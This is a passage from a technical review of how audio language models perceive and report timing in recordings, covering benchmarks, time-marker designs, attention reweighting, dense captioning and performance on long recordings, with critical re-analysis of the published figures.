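A general caption is surprisingly helpful for questions about time, perhaps because captions tend to list sounds in the order they occur. A reader of "A tap runs, then a pan sizzles and an alarm beeps" can tell that the tap came before the alarm, even though the caption gives no times.

The scores fit this explanation. Given only the caption, the four models averaged 66% on earliest start, 62% on longest duration and 56% on latest end. Someone describing a clip is likely to begin with the first sound, but the last sound mentioned may not be the last to end, because a hum mentioned at the beginning may continue throughout. For duration, a reader can often guess that rain lasts longer than a slammed door.

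TREA provides more direct evidence. SALMONN scored 34% on order when it answered the questions itself. When it only described each clip, without being given the question, and Llama answered from the description, the score rose to 69%. The score on duration rose only from 42% to 47%, as one would expect if the descriptions listed sounds in sequence but didn't include how long they lasted. Llama is a much larger model, but it couldn't have recovered the order from descriptions that didn't contain it. SALMONN had therefore detected the order and could describe it, but often failed to use it when answering multiple-choice questions.

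The quality of the captions matters. When Llama answered from each model's captions, the order score fell from 61% to 51% for Qwen2-Audio and from 32.5% to 20.5% for WavLLM.

Captions can also help on the questions from Kulkarni and colleagues because some of the wrong options are sounds that weren't in the clip. If a caption includes rain but not a siren or a dog, a model can rule out the siren and the dog without any information about time. The published scores don't separate this effect from the effect of order. One test would be to shuffle the sounds in each caption. If the caption-only score on earliest start then dropped sharply, order was the main clue. Another would be to report the score from always choosing the option that appears first in the caption.

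This also explains why captions can help on one test and hurt on another. STAR-Bench shuffles the pieces before presenting them, so mentioning them in sequence doesn't reveal their original order. A caption has to convey what each piece sounds like, which is much harder. When a question asks which sound came first, a high caption-only score may mean that the caption already contains the answer, so it doesn't prove that the question is about something other than time.

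### Changing what the model attends to

If models neglect the audio, making them pay more attention to it should help. Kulkarni and colleagues tried this with Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, whose weights, code and training data are all public. In each attention head, the model computes a score sⱼ for every token j in its input and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

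The researchers changed the scores of the audio tokens in two ways:

Upweighting: sⱼ → sⱼ + α|sⱼ|

Scaling: sⱼ → αsⱼ

Upweighting raises the score of every audio token, so the audio as a whole gets more attention. Scaling mainly changes how the model divides its attention among the audio tokens. Suppose two audio tokens have scores of 2 and 1. The first gets about 2.7 (e¹) times as much weight as the second. Scaling by 2 makes the scores 4 and 2 and raises the ratio to 7.4, which concentrates attention on the first token. Scaling by 0.2 makes them 0.4 and 0.2 and lowers the ratio to 1.2, which spreads attention almost evenly.

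The researchers applied these changes to questions the models had got wrong and counted how many they then got right. The changes worked best when they affected the attention of both the last token of the prompt and the key word, such as "earliest". For Audio Flamingo 3, sharpening corrected 20.5% of the errors and upweighting at most 15.8%. For DeSTA2.5-Audio, smoothing corrected 20.1% and upweighting 10.1%. The researchers conclude that how attention is distributed across the recording matters more than the total amount.

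The formulas make that conclusion less certain for Audio Flamingo 3. Upweighting with α = 0.5 multiplies positive scores by 1.5, while sharpening multiplies them by 2. The two methods move scores in opposite directions only when the scores are negative, with upweighting moving them towards zero and sharpening moving them further away. Upweighting may therefore have corrected fewer errors partly because it changed the scores less. The DeSTA2.5-Audio comparison is better evidence, since smoothing shrinks positive scores and upweighting increases them.

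Correcting a fifth of the errors is also a modest result, because a model that guessed afresh among the four options would correct a quarter of them. Guessing would make many right answers wrong too, which this measure doesn't include. When the researchers applied scaling to every layer and tested all the questions, Audio Flamingo 3's average accuracy fell from about 58% to 49%, and DeSTA2.5-Audio's fell from about 53% to 52%.

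They then changed one layer at a time. Sharpening worked best at layer 20 of Audio Flamingo 3, and smoothing worked best at layer 9 of DeSTA2.5-Audio. With these settings, average accuracy over both models and all three tasks rose from 55.9% to 59.1%, without further training.

That gain of 3.2 points is probably an overestimate. The researchers describe no separate set of questions for choosing the layer and the value of α, so they appear to have chosen both on the same questions they used to measure the gain. Trying every layer and keeping the best will usually produce some improvement by luck, even if none of the changes really helps. They could check how much of the gain is real by choosing the layer on half of the questions and testing it on the other half. They present the gain as preliminary and note that their experiments can't rule out other causes, such as an encoder that captures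 the sound poorly.

### Results from later models

Most of these scores come from models that are now old. TREA's published results cover models from 2023 and 2024. The newest closed models in STAR-Bench are the June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5, and its project page lists results for version 0.5 of the test, with a note that those for version 1.0 will follow. There appear to be no published scores for Gemini 3, or for Qwen3.5-Omni and its successors, on these two tests or the one from Kulkarni and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so much better than the open models of its time that their results may be a poor guide to the best current models.

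Tests of somewhat newer open models show a similar pattern. *Augmenting Large Audio-Language Models with Frame-Level Grounding for Fine-Grained Temporal Perception* tested Qwen3-Omni on questions about time, without the separate tool for locating sounds. The model scored 71.5% on order, 53.5% on when sounds start and end, 50.9% on duration and 43.9% on counting.

But a model's weakness on one test can disappear on another. In *TRACE* (2026), Qwen3-Omni correctly answered 92.9% of the counting questions about the test's reference scenes, more than twice its score on the other set. Yet it scored only 61.4% when asked whether a sound was present in a recording that contained it. A model that misses so many sounds should struggle to count them, so these counting questions may be unusually easy to guess.

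*TRACE* also found large differences between models on order. Kimi-Audio scored 70.9%, but Audio Flamingo Next scored only 31.2%, although it is newer and has a component designed to represent time. Audio Flamingo Next scored 87.3% on questions about sounds that were absent from the recording.

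## Saying when a sound occurs

In *Not in Sync*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked four audio language models to name the second in which a sound starts. Their main tests use STARSS22, a collection of real recordings with annotated sounds, cut into windows of 5 to 120 seconds. They told each model which kinds of sound a window contained and asked for the earliest start of each kind, so the models only had to work out when the sounds began.

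To measure whether answers lean early or late, they defined the Temporal Bias Index (TBI), which is the average error with its sign:

TBI = (1/N) Σᵢ (t̂ᵢ − tᵢ)

Here t̂ᵢ is the model's answer, tᵢ the true start and N the number of usable answers. A negative TBI means the answers are too early on average. Opposite errors cancel out, so a model that is six seconds early on one sound and six seconds late on another has a TBI of zero, although its mean absolute error is six seconds. On recorded talks, the four models had TBIs between −4.7 and −6.2 seconds. PretrainedSED, a specialised sound event detector, had a TBI of −0.5 seconds.

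The mean absolute errors on STARSS22, in seconds, were:

| Window length | 5 s | 30 s | 60 s | 90 s | 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Mini | 0.90 | 6.58 | 12.69 | 18.32 | 23.45 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.50 | 5.12 | 12.23 | 18.12 | 30.80 |
| Aero-1-Audio | 2.51 | 6.24 | 13.61 | 23.02 | 27.08 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.57 | 2.67 | 10.48 | 21.90 | 25.06 |
| PretrainedSED (detector) | 0.20 | 1.16 | 1.72 | 3.10 | 2.87 |
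| Always answering the midpoint | 1.25 | 7.50 | 15.00 | 22.50 | 30.00 |

The last row is a calculation, not a result from the paper. It gives the expected error of a model that ignores the recording and always answers with the middle of the window, if sounds are equally likely to start at any moment. For a window of length L, this is

(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ |t − L/2| dt = L/4

or 30 seconds for a two-minute window. At that length the four models missed by 23 to 31 seconds, so they did little better than someone who hadn't heard the recording. The detector missed by 2.9 seconds.

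Real sounds don't start at uniformly random times, which probably makes the models look better here than they are. The question asks for the earliest start, and when a kind of sound occurs several times in a window, the first tends to come early. If each kind occurred twice at random times in a two-minute window, the best fixed answer would be about 35 seconds. It would miss by about 23 seconds on average, which is as good as Voxtral, the best of the four models.

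Timing errors are more informative when compared with the error from always answering the window's midpoint, which grows in proportion to the window's length. Yao and colleagues describe the errors as growing faster than the recordings, citing a 26-fold increase in Voxtral's error on sounds it had detected between the shortest and longest windows. The windows grew 24-fold, so the midpoint error would also have grown 24-fold. Kimi-Audio's error was 36% of the midpoint error at 30 seconds, 70% at one minute and 97% at 90 seconds. It could evidently time sounds in short windows but had almost entirely lost that ability by 90 seconds.

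The figures for the longest windows are unreliable. The averages leave out answers with no readable time, and Kimi-Audio produced only eight usable answers at two minutes, compared with 125 for the detector. The paper's appendix also lists errors of 14.8 and 25.6 seconds for Qwen2-Audio on the two parts of the data, which can't average 30.8 seconds.

### Errors that look like guesses

In a separate experiment, Yao and colleagues placed sounds in different fifths of a clip. From the first fifth to the last, Voxtral's average error in one-minute clips was 23.9, 19.0, 14.7, 19.8 and 30.3 seconds. They suggest that this U shape comes from the model's early layers, where attention is strongest at the start and end of the recording. Their evidence is a case study of a different model, Qwen2-Audio, on one 30-second clip of a talk. In that model's later layers, attention peaked at the right phrases.

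Random guessing would produce almost the same U. If a model picked a random time between 0 and 60 seconds, its expected error for sounds in the middle of each fifth of the recording would be 24.6, 17.4, 15.0, 17.4 and 24.6 seconds, because a sound near the edge can be much further from the guess. In ten-second clips, Voxtral's errors were 0.4 to 1.7 seconds, far lower than random guessing would give. They still formed a U, so something else may bias its answers towards the middle of short clips. Nearly every standard deviation in these results is identical to the average reported with it, which looks like a reporting error, so the exact values may be unreliable.

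Short, sharp sounds were harder to time than speech. Voxtral's timing was off by 6.3 seconds for brief knocks and about 3.2 seconds for brief speech. Looping the knocks to last 7–10 seconds raised the error to 8.4 seconds, but a looped knock has many starts, so this may be weak evidence about the effect of duration.

These are all small open models from 2025 or earlier. Kutsakov and colleagues asked newer models when someone had spoken a particular phrase in meetings of 15 to 50 minutes. The median error was 290 seconds (nearly five minutes) for Qwen3-Omni and one second for Gemini 3 Flash. A model that always answered with the midpoint would be off by roughly 4 to 12 minutes, depending on the length of the meeting, so Qwen3-Omni was not far from guessing. But Gemini's result shows an audio language model can give accurate times in long recordings, at least for speech.

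### Putting a clock in the input

Audio tokens have an order but no clock time. TimeAudio, the model from Wang and colleagues, adds this information with time-aware encoding and special time markers. It also merges audio tokens within segments so that it can process longer recordings.

TimeAudio is very accurate on the kind of clip it was designed for. Kutsakov and colleagues measured an error of 0.12 seconds on questions about start times in clips of 6 to 10 seconds, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.0 for Qwen3-Omni. But on their questions about speech in recordings of up to a minute, its average IoU was 0.20, less than half Qwen3-Omni's. Shao and colleagues report that the longest recordings in TimeAudio's own dataset last two minutes, and they attribute its poor results on their test to limited training data.

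Most later models write the time as ordinary text between the audio tokens. *SALMONN-2* (2026) reuses the language model's existing tokens for digits and words, so the times need no new parameters. *MOSS-Audio Technical Report* describes a time marker after every two seconds of sound. SpotSound, a grounding model from Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), adds one every second and is also trained to answer "no" to questions about absent sounds. TimePro-RL, the method in *Towards Fine-grained Temporal Perception* (2026), adds a time to every audio token, that is, every 0.04 seconds.

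GigaChat Audio, the model Kutsakov and colleagues built at the Russian company SaluteDevices, needs far fewer, normally one a minute. The researchers compared different spacings:

| One marker every | 7 s | 15 s | 30 s | 60 s | 120 s | 240 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average IoU | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Median error (seconds) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 8.5 |
| Extra tokens | 16% | 7.5% | 3.7% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

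When markers are four minutes apart, a typical event lies about a minute from the nearest marker, yet the median error is 8.5 seconds. The model can therefore measure a distance in audio tokens fairly well once it has a known time to start from. On the meeting recordings, the error was 66 seconds without markers and 3.5 seconds with a marker every minute.

The format of the markers mattered almost as much as the spacing. Writing them as hours, minutes and seconds gave an average IoU of 0.51, while writing the same times in plain seconds gave 0.21. The model may have had trouble converting 1,740 seconds into 29 minutes. If so, plain seconds may work well enough in short clips, where the numbers stay small.

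Special timing tokens did worse than ordinary text when timing questions were rare in training. When these questions made up 4.8% of the training mix, the special tokens gave an IoU of 0.13, compared with 0.51 for ordinary text. The special tokens reached 0.55 only when a third of the mix was about timing. This may partly explain why TimeAudio, which uses special markers, does poorly outside the conditions it was trained on.

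Models with markers still need training on a range of recording lengths. Versions of GigaChat Audio trained only on short recordings failed on long ones, and versions trained only on long recordings got worse at short ones. Training on all lengths gave the best results at nearly every length.

GigaChat Audio mostly learned to time speech. A language model wrote its training questions from transcripts with a time for every word. On the clips of 6 to 10 seconds, where the questions are about when a sound starts, its error was 1.7 seconds. Always answering the midpoint of an eight-second clip would miss by about two seconds. Tracking time accurately evidently doesn't help much if the model can't detect exactly when a sound begins.

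### Getting the time out again

A model that has located a sound still has to write the time as digits. Ordinary training gives no credit for a near miss, so if a door closes at 12.3 seconds, "12.4" counts as just as wrong as "57.9". *TEMPO* replaces the single correct answer with a bell curve centred on it, with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, so that close answers get partial credit.

*Encode Once, Decode Never* (2026) trains a model to assign each moment of a recording a probability for a described event, using representations the model has already computed. Ordinary code then turns these probabilities into timestamps, so the model doesn't have to write the time. This could help where the model's internal state locates a sound better than its written answer does, as with the attention heads that Woo, Jeong and Chung examined. Models can also sometimes pick the right time from a list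 when they can't produce it.

### Drawing up a timeline and listening again

Shao and colleagues built LAT-Audio on Qwen3-Omni for recordings of up to 30 minutes. The model first processes the whole recording with half the usual number of audio tokens and writes a rough timeline, usually of two to five segments. It uses the timeline to estimate where the answer lies, then cuts out that part of the recording and processes it again at full resolution. It can repeat this until it produces an answer, with a limit of four steps.

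The model first learned to write timelines, then to follow complete examples of searching and listening. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded it for the IoU of its final answer and for each step that moved the midpoint of its chosen span closer to that of the true span.

The researchers tested it on LAT-Bench, which has 40 hours of Chinese and English recordings and about 1,000 questions that ask for a time span. Each cell gives the Chinese result followed by the English one:

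| | Average IoU | IoU of at least 0.5 | IoU of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT-Audio | 0.47 / 0.50 | 49.0% / 54.1% | 32.6% / 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 / 0.45 | 48.7% / 53.9% | 26.1% / 27.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.35 / 0.41 | 32.8% / 44.8% | 22.8% / 22.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.15 / 0.16 | 12.4% / 16.0% | 7.0% / 7.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, one-minute pieces | 0.23 / 0.26 | 22.2% / 25.8% | 14.4% / 15.5% |
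| Qwen3-Omni, trained on questions and answers only | 0.36 / 0.39 | 38.6% / 41.7% | 21.7% / 24.5% |

LAT-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Pro find roughly the right span equally often. LAT-Audio places the boundaries more accurately, as one would expect, since it listens again at full resolution. On another test, where the task is to find the advertisements in recordings, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an IoU of 0.5 more often than LAT-Audio (55.6% against 51.4%).

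Plain training on timed questions and answers accounts for about two-thirds of LAT-Audio's improvement over Qwen3-Omni. The timeline, the repeated listening and the reinforcement learning together account for the rest. The average IoU was 0.42 in Chinese and 0.45 in English without the timeline, and 0.39 and 0.40 without the repeated listening.

One shortcut is to cut the recording into pieces and search each separately. This helped Qwen3-Omni but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average IoU to 0.36 in Chinese and 0.41 in English. Shao and colleagues attribute Gemini's lower score to missing context. Their procedure may also have contributed, because it stops at the first piece in which the model reports the event. If a model has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting the event in each piece, it has only a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of making no false report in the ten pieces before an event in the middle of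 a 20-minute recording.

The labels may favour both of the leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the annotations in five-minute pieces, and people then checked and corrected them. LAT-Audio trained on other recordings that the researchers had labelled in much the same way, so it had learned where the boundaries in these labels tend to fall. Both models' grounding scores also fell as recordings got longer, from 68.4 to 35.2 for LAT-Audio and from 62.6 to 16.1 for Gemini.

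### Listing every event in a recording

Grounding questions ask about one event at a time, and that event is normally present in the recording. Dense audio captioning is harder because the model has to find all the events itself and may report some that never happened. *ATTEST* (Chaubey, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for this called EgoSCAPE, which has 700 clips of up to five minutes from videos recorded with wearable cameras. The clips average 67 seconds and have about 54 events each, most of them very short.

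Qwen3-Omni, Whisper and a detector produced the first annotations, with help from the video. Three people then checked each annotation by listening and looking at the waveform. They agreed with one another on about 91% of the events.

ATTEST is also the name of the researchers' training method, which does not change the model's design or add time markers. It uses a form of reinforcement learning in which the model describes each recording eight times and learns from the differences between the descriptions. Besides a reward for matching the true events, the method has three unusual features.

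The first is a penalty for events that the model reports even when it can't hear them. The researchers silence random windows that make up about 30% of a recording, and the model describes this altered version once. For each event j that the model reported inside one of those windows in the intact recording, the score is

χⱼ = −max [IoU(j, j′) × similarity(j, j′)]

where j′ stands for any event that the model still reports in the window after the silencing, and similarity compares the two descriptions on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the researchers silence the kitchen recording from 3:00 to 3:30. In the intact version, the model reported footsteps from 3:09 to 3:14. If it still reports the same footsteps from 3:10 to 3:15 after the silencing, the two spans share four seconds out of six, and the score is −0.67.

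The footsteps in the intact recording were real, so this penalises a correct report. It does so because the model would have reported them anyway, perhaps because people usually hurry when an alarm goes off. The separate reward for matching true events encourages the model to keep reporting the footsteps, but to base the report on the sound.

The second feature rewards the model for attending to the part of the recording it is describing. The model's score is the share of its audio attention that falls within the event's reported span, divided by the span's share of the recording. Five seconds of footsteps take up one-sixtieth of the five-minute kitchen recording, so if 5% of the attention goes there, the ratio is 3. The researchers cap the ratio at 5, because otherwise the model could raise its reward by reporting very short events.

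The third feature gives credit for each event separately. In standard training of this kind, each description gets a single score, which applies to every word in it. If a description gets the window right and ten other events wrong, the words about the window get the same low score as the rest. ATTEST instead compares how well the eight attempts described the same event and applies the result only to the words about that event. If two attempts time the window well and six miss it, those two get strong credit for it, however accurate the rest of each description is.

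### What the training changed

The researchers scored the descriptions in several ways. For event F1, they allowed an error of up to half a second in an event's start time. Segment F1 compares which sounds are active from moment to moment, so it penalises inexact boundaries less. The hallucination rate is the percentage of reported events that match no annotated event and that a separate audio model also fails to detect.

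| | Event F1 | Segment F1 | Hallucinated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.084 | 0.276 | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.091 | 0.197 | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o Audio | 0.059 | 0.186 | 48.4% |
| TimeAudio, ten-second pieces | 0.256 | 0.344 | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.021 | 0.035 | 48.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni after supervised training | 0.320 | 0.303 | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni with TimePro-RL | 0.349 | 0.348 | 31.3% |
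| Qwen2.5-Omni with ATTEST | 0.371 | 0.355 | 30.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's event F1 is very low, but its segment F1 is much closer to that of the trained models. It seems to detect reasonably well which sounds are active at a given time, but to divide them into events differently or place their starts more than half a second off. The trained models learned how finely to divide the sound from similar recordings annotated by the same automatic process, which probably explains some of their lead.

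Supervised training, in which the model learns from correct descriptions, produced about 85% of Qwen2.5-Omni's total gain in event F1. It barely changed how often the model hallucinated events, and it made hallucinations more frequent in the two other models trained, Qwen3-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3. Reinforcement learning reduced them. With only the reward for matching true events, the rate fell from 47.2% to 38.2%, and the full method lowered it to 30.5%. Leaving out the silencing penalty raised the rate to 37.2%, a larger increase than leaving out any other component caused. About three in ten reported events are therefore still hallucinated after the full training, although Chaubey and colleagues describe the resulting predictions as free of hallucinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a similar rate without this training.

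TimePro-RL came close to ATTEST on this test, but its markers, one every 0.04 seconds, add 7,500 tokens to a five-minute recording. They may also interfere with other abilities. On MMAR, all three models lost 2.1 to 2.4 points with TimePro-RL and gained 0.7 to 1.7 points with ATTEST. Each loss is within the margin of error for 1,000 questions, though all three models declined. Markers this frequent are an extreme case, so these results don't show that one marker a minute would do the same harm.

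The models also improved on grounding tests they hadn't trained on, but unevenly. On Clotho-Moment, which has artificial one-minute recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni's share of answers with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 41% to 91%. On CASTELLA, which has real recordings averaging nearly three and a half minutes, it rose from 9% to only 30%. SpotSound also scored 91% on Clotho-Moment but only 18% on CASTELLA. High scores on artificial recordings therefore don't reliably predict high scores on real ones.

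Artificial recordings are also a poor substitute for real ones in training. Chaubey and colleagues trained one version of the model on real long recordings and another on short clips joined end to end. On EgoSCAPE clips longer than two minutes, 33.2% of the events reported by the version trained on real recordings were hallucinated, compared with 43.8% for the version trained on joined clips. Joined clips lack the continuity of a real scene, where one event often makes the next more likely.

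### Timelines for recordings of two hours

*LongCap* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) captions a recording piece by piece, whereas most dense captioning models take in the whole recording before they write anything. The model takes in a piece of 8 to 32 seconds, writes down the events that ended in it, and then moves on to the next piece. It keeps the earlier audio and what it has already written in its context.

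The model gives times relative to the start of the current piece, and a program adds the time at which the piece began. If an event began before the piece, the model writes a negative start time. For example, if a piece of the kitchen recording started at 3:12, the pan's sound would start at −102 seconds and stop at 18 seconds. The model therefore never has to calculate its position in a two-hour film, but it still has to keep track of when a sound started if the sound lasts longer than one piece.

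The researchers tested these choices on the simpler task of transcribing speech and marking who spoke when. They measured diarization error, which is the time in which a system missed speech, reported speech that wasn't there or named the wrong speaker, divided by the total speaking time. On recordings of about an hour, a small model that worked piece by piece had an error of 20.3%, while a version that took in the whole recording first had an error of 109.1%. The error can exceed 100% because a system can report far more speech than there was. Versions that gave times from the start of the recording failed completely on recordings longer than 20 minutes, the maximum length they had trained on, but versions that gave relative times did not.

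The best speech version also did well on CHiME-6, a set of recordings of natural conversation up to two hours and 40 minutes long. Its diarization error, which measures mistakes about who spoke when, was 29.0%, compared with 79.1% for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. When the researchers joined recordings into 16 hours of sound, it transcribed the words about as accurately as before but got worse at identifying who spoke when, which they attribute to the growing number of voices.

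Tian and colleagues use a similar measure, the timeline error rate, for sounds of all kinds. If the tap ran from 0:20 to 1:05 and a model says it ran from 0:30 to 1:20, the model misses 10 seconds and adds 15. The error is 25 seconds out of 45, or 56%. LongCap's larger models had timeline errors of about 12% on clips of up to a minute. On full recordings of 94 to 117 minutes, the errors were 41.1% and 39.6%, even after training on recordings of up to 40 minutes.

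The long test has only four recordings (two films and two television shows), so these figures could change a lot with different material. LongCap's timelines were more accurate than those of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro on shorter segments of the same recordings. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus drafted the annotations, which should have favoured it, though human annotators changed about half of the boundaries in the long recordings. LongCap was also trained partly on labels written by Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, so it may share some of that model's tendencies.

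### Whether the limit is training or architecture

For recordings of a few minutes, most of the evidence suggests that models time sounds poorly because of their training. Supervised training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's event F1 from 0.021 to 0.320 without any change to its design, and simple training on timed questions more than doubled Qwen3-Omni's average IoU on LAT-Bench. Training could not have helped so much if the encoder had discarded the timing or the language model had no way to express it. The original models had probably been trained on too few examples with precise times.

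Some of the improvement does not carry over to other tests. A model can learn where one set of annotators puts boundaries without getting much better at timing in general. LAT-Audio learned to write timelines for half-hour recordings, yet it scored 0.184 on EgoSCAPE's timeline task, below the 0.255 of the Qwen3-Omni model without that training. The score measures how well descriptions match for segments that overlap enough in time. TimeAudio is precise in ten-second clips, but its average IoU on LAT-Bench was only 0.025 in English.

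Training alone has not been enough for models to locate sounds in time in longer recordings. The clearest evidence comes from two versions of GigaChat Audio that differed only in whether they used time markers. On recordings of up to a minute, the average IoU was 0.41 with markers and 0.38 without. At two to five minutes, it was 0.53 with markers and 0.34 without, and the gap was widest at 20 to 40 minutes. LongCap's comparison of whole recordings with short pieces also shows that how the model receives the sound has a large effect. ATTEST used no markers, but its test recordings last no more than five minutes.

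These changes affect the form of the input and output more than the network itself. GigaChat Audio and LongCap still have the usual encoder, connector and language model. Yao and colleagues' conclusion that the errors reflect a fundamental limitation of the architecture is therefore misleading. We also can't assume that more training data would fix everything, because nobody has shown that a model without markers or pieces can learn to give reliable times across an hour. Gemini 3 Flash is accurate in long meetings, but Google has not published enough about its training and input format for us to tell which is responsible.

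Neither explanation fully covers everyday sounds in real recordings. UVCOM, a model specialised for finding described moments in sound, was trained on CASTELLA, and 30% of its answers there reached an IoU of at least 0.5. That is no better than Qwen2.5-Omni with ATTEST. Some of the remaining errors may therefore come from the sounds, which often fade in, overlap or have no clear end.

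## What happens as recordings get longer

Nearly every study that compares short and long recordings finds that audio language models do worse on the long ones, sometimes far worse. But longer recordings usually differ in other ways too. The relevant sounds may take up a smaller share of the recording, part of it may not fit into the model, the question may be harder, or the answer may be too long for the model to write. Unless a study separates these factors, it is hard to tell from the size of the drop why the model did worse.

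### From half a minute to an hour

*BLAB* (Brutally Long Audio Bench; Ahia, Bartelds and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 833 hours of interviews, podcasts and speeches from YouTube, in recordings that average 51 minutes. In three of its eight tasks, the model must give the time spans of every word, of names of a certain kind (such as films), or of advertisements. In another it must count the speakers. Two tasks are about emotion, and in the last two the model must give the length of either the whole recording or an event such as a harmonica solo.

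Of the six models tested, only Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Pro could take the full recordings. To measure the effect of length, the researchers cut clips of up to 30 seconds from the same material and asked the same kinds of questions about them. Each cell gives the score for Flash, then Pro, in per cent:

| Task | Full recordings | Clips of up to 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Timing every word (F1) | 1.1 / 0.2 | 30.2 / 8.6 |
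| Timing names (F1) | 3.0 / 2.1 | 45.5 / 49.6 |
| Counting speakers | 8.0 / 8.5 | 17.5 / 31.0 |
| Length of the recording, within 2 seconds | 3.5 / 2.5 | 31.0 / 34.5 |
| Length of an event, within 2 seconds | 5.0 / 4.0 | 36.2 / 29.1 |

The drop in the first row mostly reflects a limit on output length rather than poor hearing. The full recordings for this task contain about 10,200 words each, but the Gemini models could write only about 8,000 tokens, enough to give times for about 261 words. Flash timed about 24% of these correctly, or 64 words per recording. That makes its F1 2 × 64 / (261 + 10,200), or 1.2%, almost exactly the score it got. Even if all 261 had been right, it would have scored only 5%. The model probably started from the beginning, in which case it stopped after about a minute and a half and the score doesn't measure how well it can time words in the rest of the hour.

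The second row is much better evidence. A recording has 46 names on average, and giving the time of each would take roughly 1,400 tokens, well within the limit. The models picked out 27% of the names in the full recordings but put them at the wrong times.

The other rows compare questions of unequal difficulty. The full recordings have between 4 and 80 speakers, but a 30-second clip has room for far fewer than 80. When the task is to estimate a recording's length, the two-second tolerance is about 7% of a 30-second clip but 0.1% of a 27-minute file, the average for that task. The clips' lengths are also easier to guess without listening, because they average about 26 seconds and can't exceed 30. A model that always answered "28" might often be right.

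Neither model reached 50% on any of these tasks even with half a minute of audio, so length wasn't the only problem. The highest full-length scores were on multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotions, where Pro got 64% right. That set has only 44 questions and no short version for comparison.

The models tested in BLAB, which date from early 2025, are also out of date. In the meeting tests by Kutsakov and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash timed phrases accurately in long recordings, so the near-zero timing scores in BLAB do not show a limit on what such models can do.

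### Twenty minutes of synthetic speech

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ChronosAudio*, tested 16 models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro, at three lengths. A speech synthesiser read out text from SQuAD, a set of Wikipedia passages with questions. There are 3,000 short recordings (30 seconds to 5 minutes), 2,000 of middle length (5 to 10 minutes) and 1,000 long ones (10 to 20 minutes). Each comes with six tasks, which makes 36,000 items. Three language models graded the answers. The scores below are for short, middle and long recordings:

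| Task | Eight open models | Eight closed models | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the last word | 13.8 / 7.5 / 0.0 | 13.9 / 4.0 / 0.2 | 26.7 / 5.0 / 0.3 |
| Say when a sentence occurs | 3.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 4.5 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Transcribe everything | 28.1 / 9.5 / 0.0 | 44.4 / 18.2 / 6.9 | 45.8 / 24.2 / 13.9 |
| Transcribe one speaker | 9.7 / 4.4 / 2.0 | 12.9 / 6.4 / 1.1 | 11.3 / 7.8 / 0.5 |
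| Answer a question about the content | 22.1 / 10.7 / 3.9 | 27.6 / 13.1 / 3.9 | 32.0 / 13.9 / 4.3 |
| Summarise | 41.0 / 32.8 / 14.1 | 76.5 / 65.9 / 62.2 | 81.2 / 75.4 / 70.3 |

Luo and colleagues report losses of more than 90% on some tasks, and the table supports this for naming the last word and, in the open models, for transcription. Their main example, the claim that closed models fell from 42.66 to 3.86 on transcription (a loss of 91%), is weaker. Most of their averages for closed models leave out Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Omni-Turbo, which did best on the long recordings. The averages in the table include all eight closed models and give a loss of 84%.

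Percentage losses also mean little when the starting score is close to zero. An answer about when a sentence occurs scores zero unless it is within a tenth of a second of the correct time. Even in very short clips, Gemini 3 Flash is off by more than that on average. On this task, an error of one second therefore gets the same score as an error of ten minutes.

Summaries are the exception, with Gemini 3.0 Pro keeping 87% of its score from short to long recordings, while its score for the last word fell almost to zero. An encyclopedia passage keeps returning to its main topic, so a model can summarise it tolerably after missing a good part of it, but the last word occurs only once.

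The paper reports a total of 237 hours of audio, but 6,000 recordings of the stated lengths would last at least 358 hours, so it is unclear how long the recordings were.

### What a falling score can mean

Suppose the phone in the kitchen keeps recording for an hour, and nothing happens after the first five minutes. The tap still ran for 45 seconds, and the question is still how long it ran. A model that answers correctly on the five-minute recording but fails on the hour-long one has trouble with the extra 55 minutes. If the door instead closes 30 times during the hour, counting the closings is harder for people too.

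Ahia and colleagues placed 30-second clips inside an hour of noise or silence and asked models how many people were speaking. They moved each clip to different positions but kept the clip, question and answer the same. Gemini did best when the clip was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle, a pattern already found in language models reading long texts. Steady noise around the clip hurt performance more than silence did. Two smaller models, tested with five minutes of noise, showed different patterns. Phi-4 did better with the clip in the middle, and Audio Flamingo 2 did worse wherever the clip was.

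This design rules out harder questions and longer answers as explanations, but it doesn't separate the effect of the recording's length from the effect of how much of it is relevant. Adding an hour of noise shrinks the relevant part from the whole recording to less than 1% of it. An experiment could separate the two effects by keeping the recording at an hour and having a speaker state the same fact once, ten times or a hundred times.

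A model may also never receive the end of the recording. In ChronosAudio's last-word task, cutting off even the final second removes the answer. He and colleagues list the longest input for Qwen2-Audio as 30 seconds, which is the lower limit for ChronosAudio's short recordings, so its score of zero on long recordings is almost no evidence about its memory. Qwen2.5-Omni accepts about 21 minutes, so the long recordings should just have fitted, but it also scored zero.

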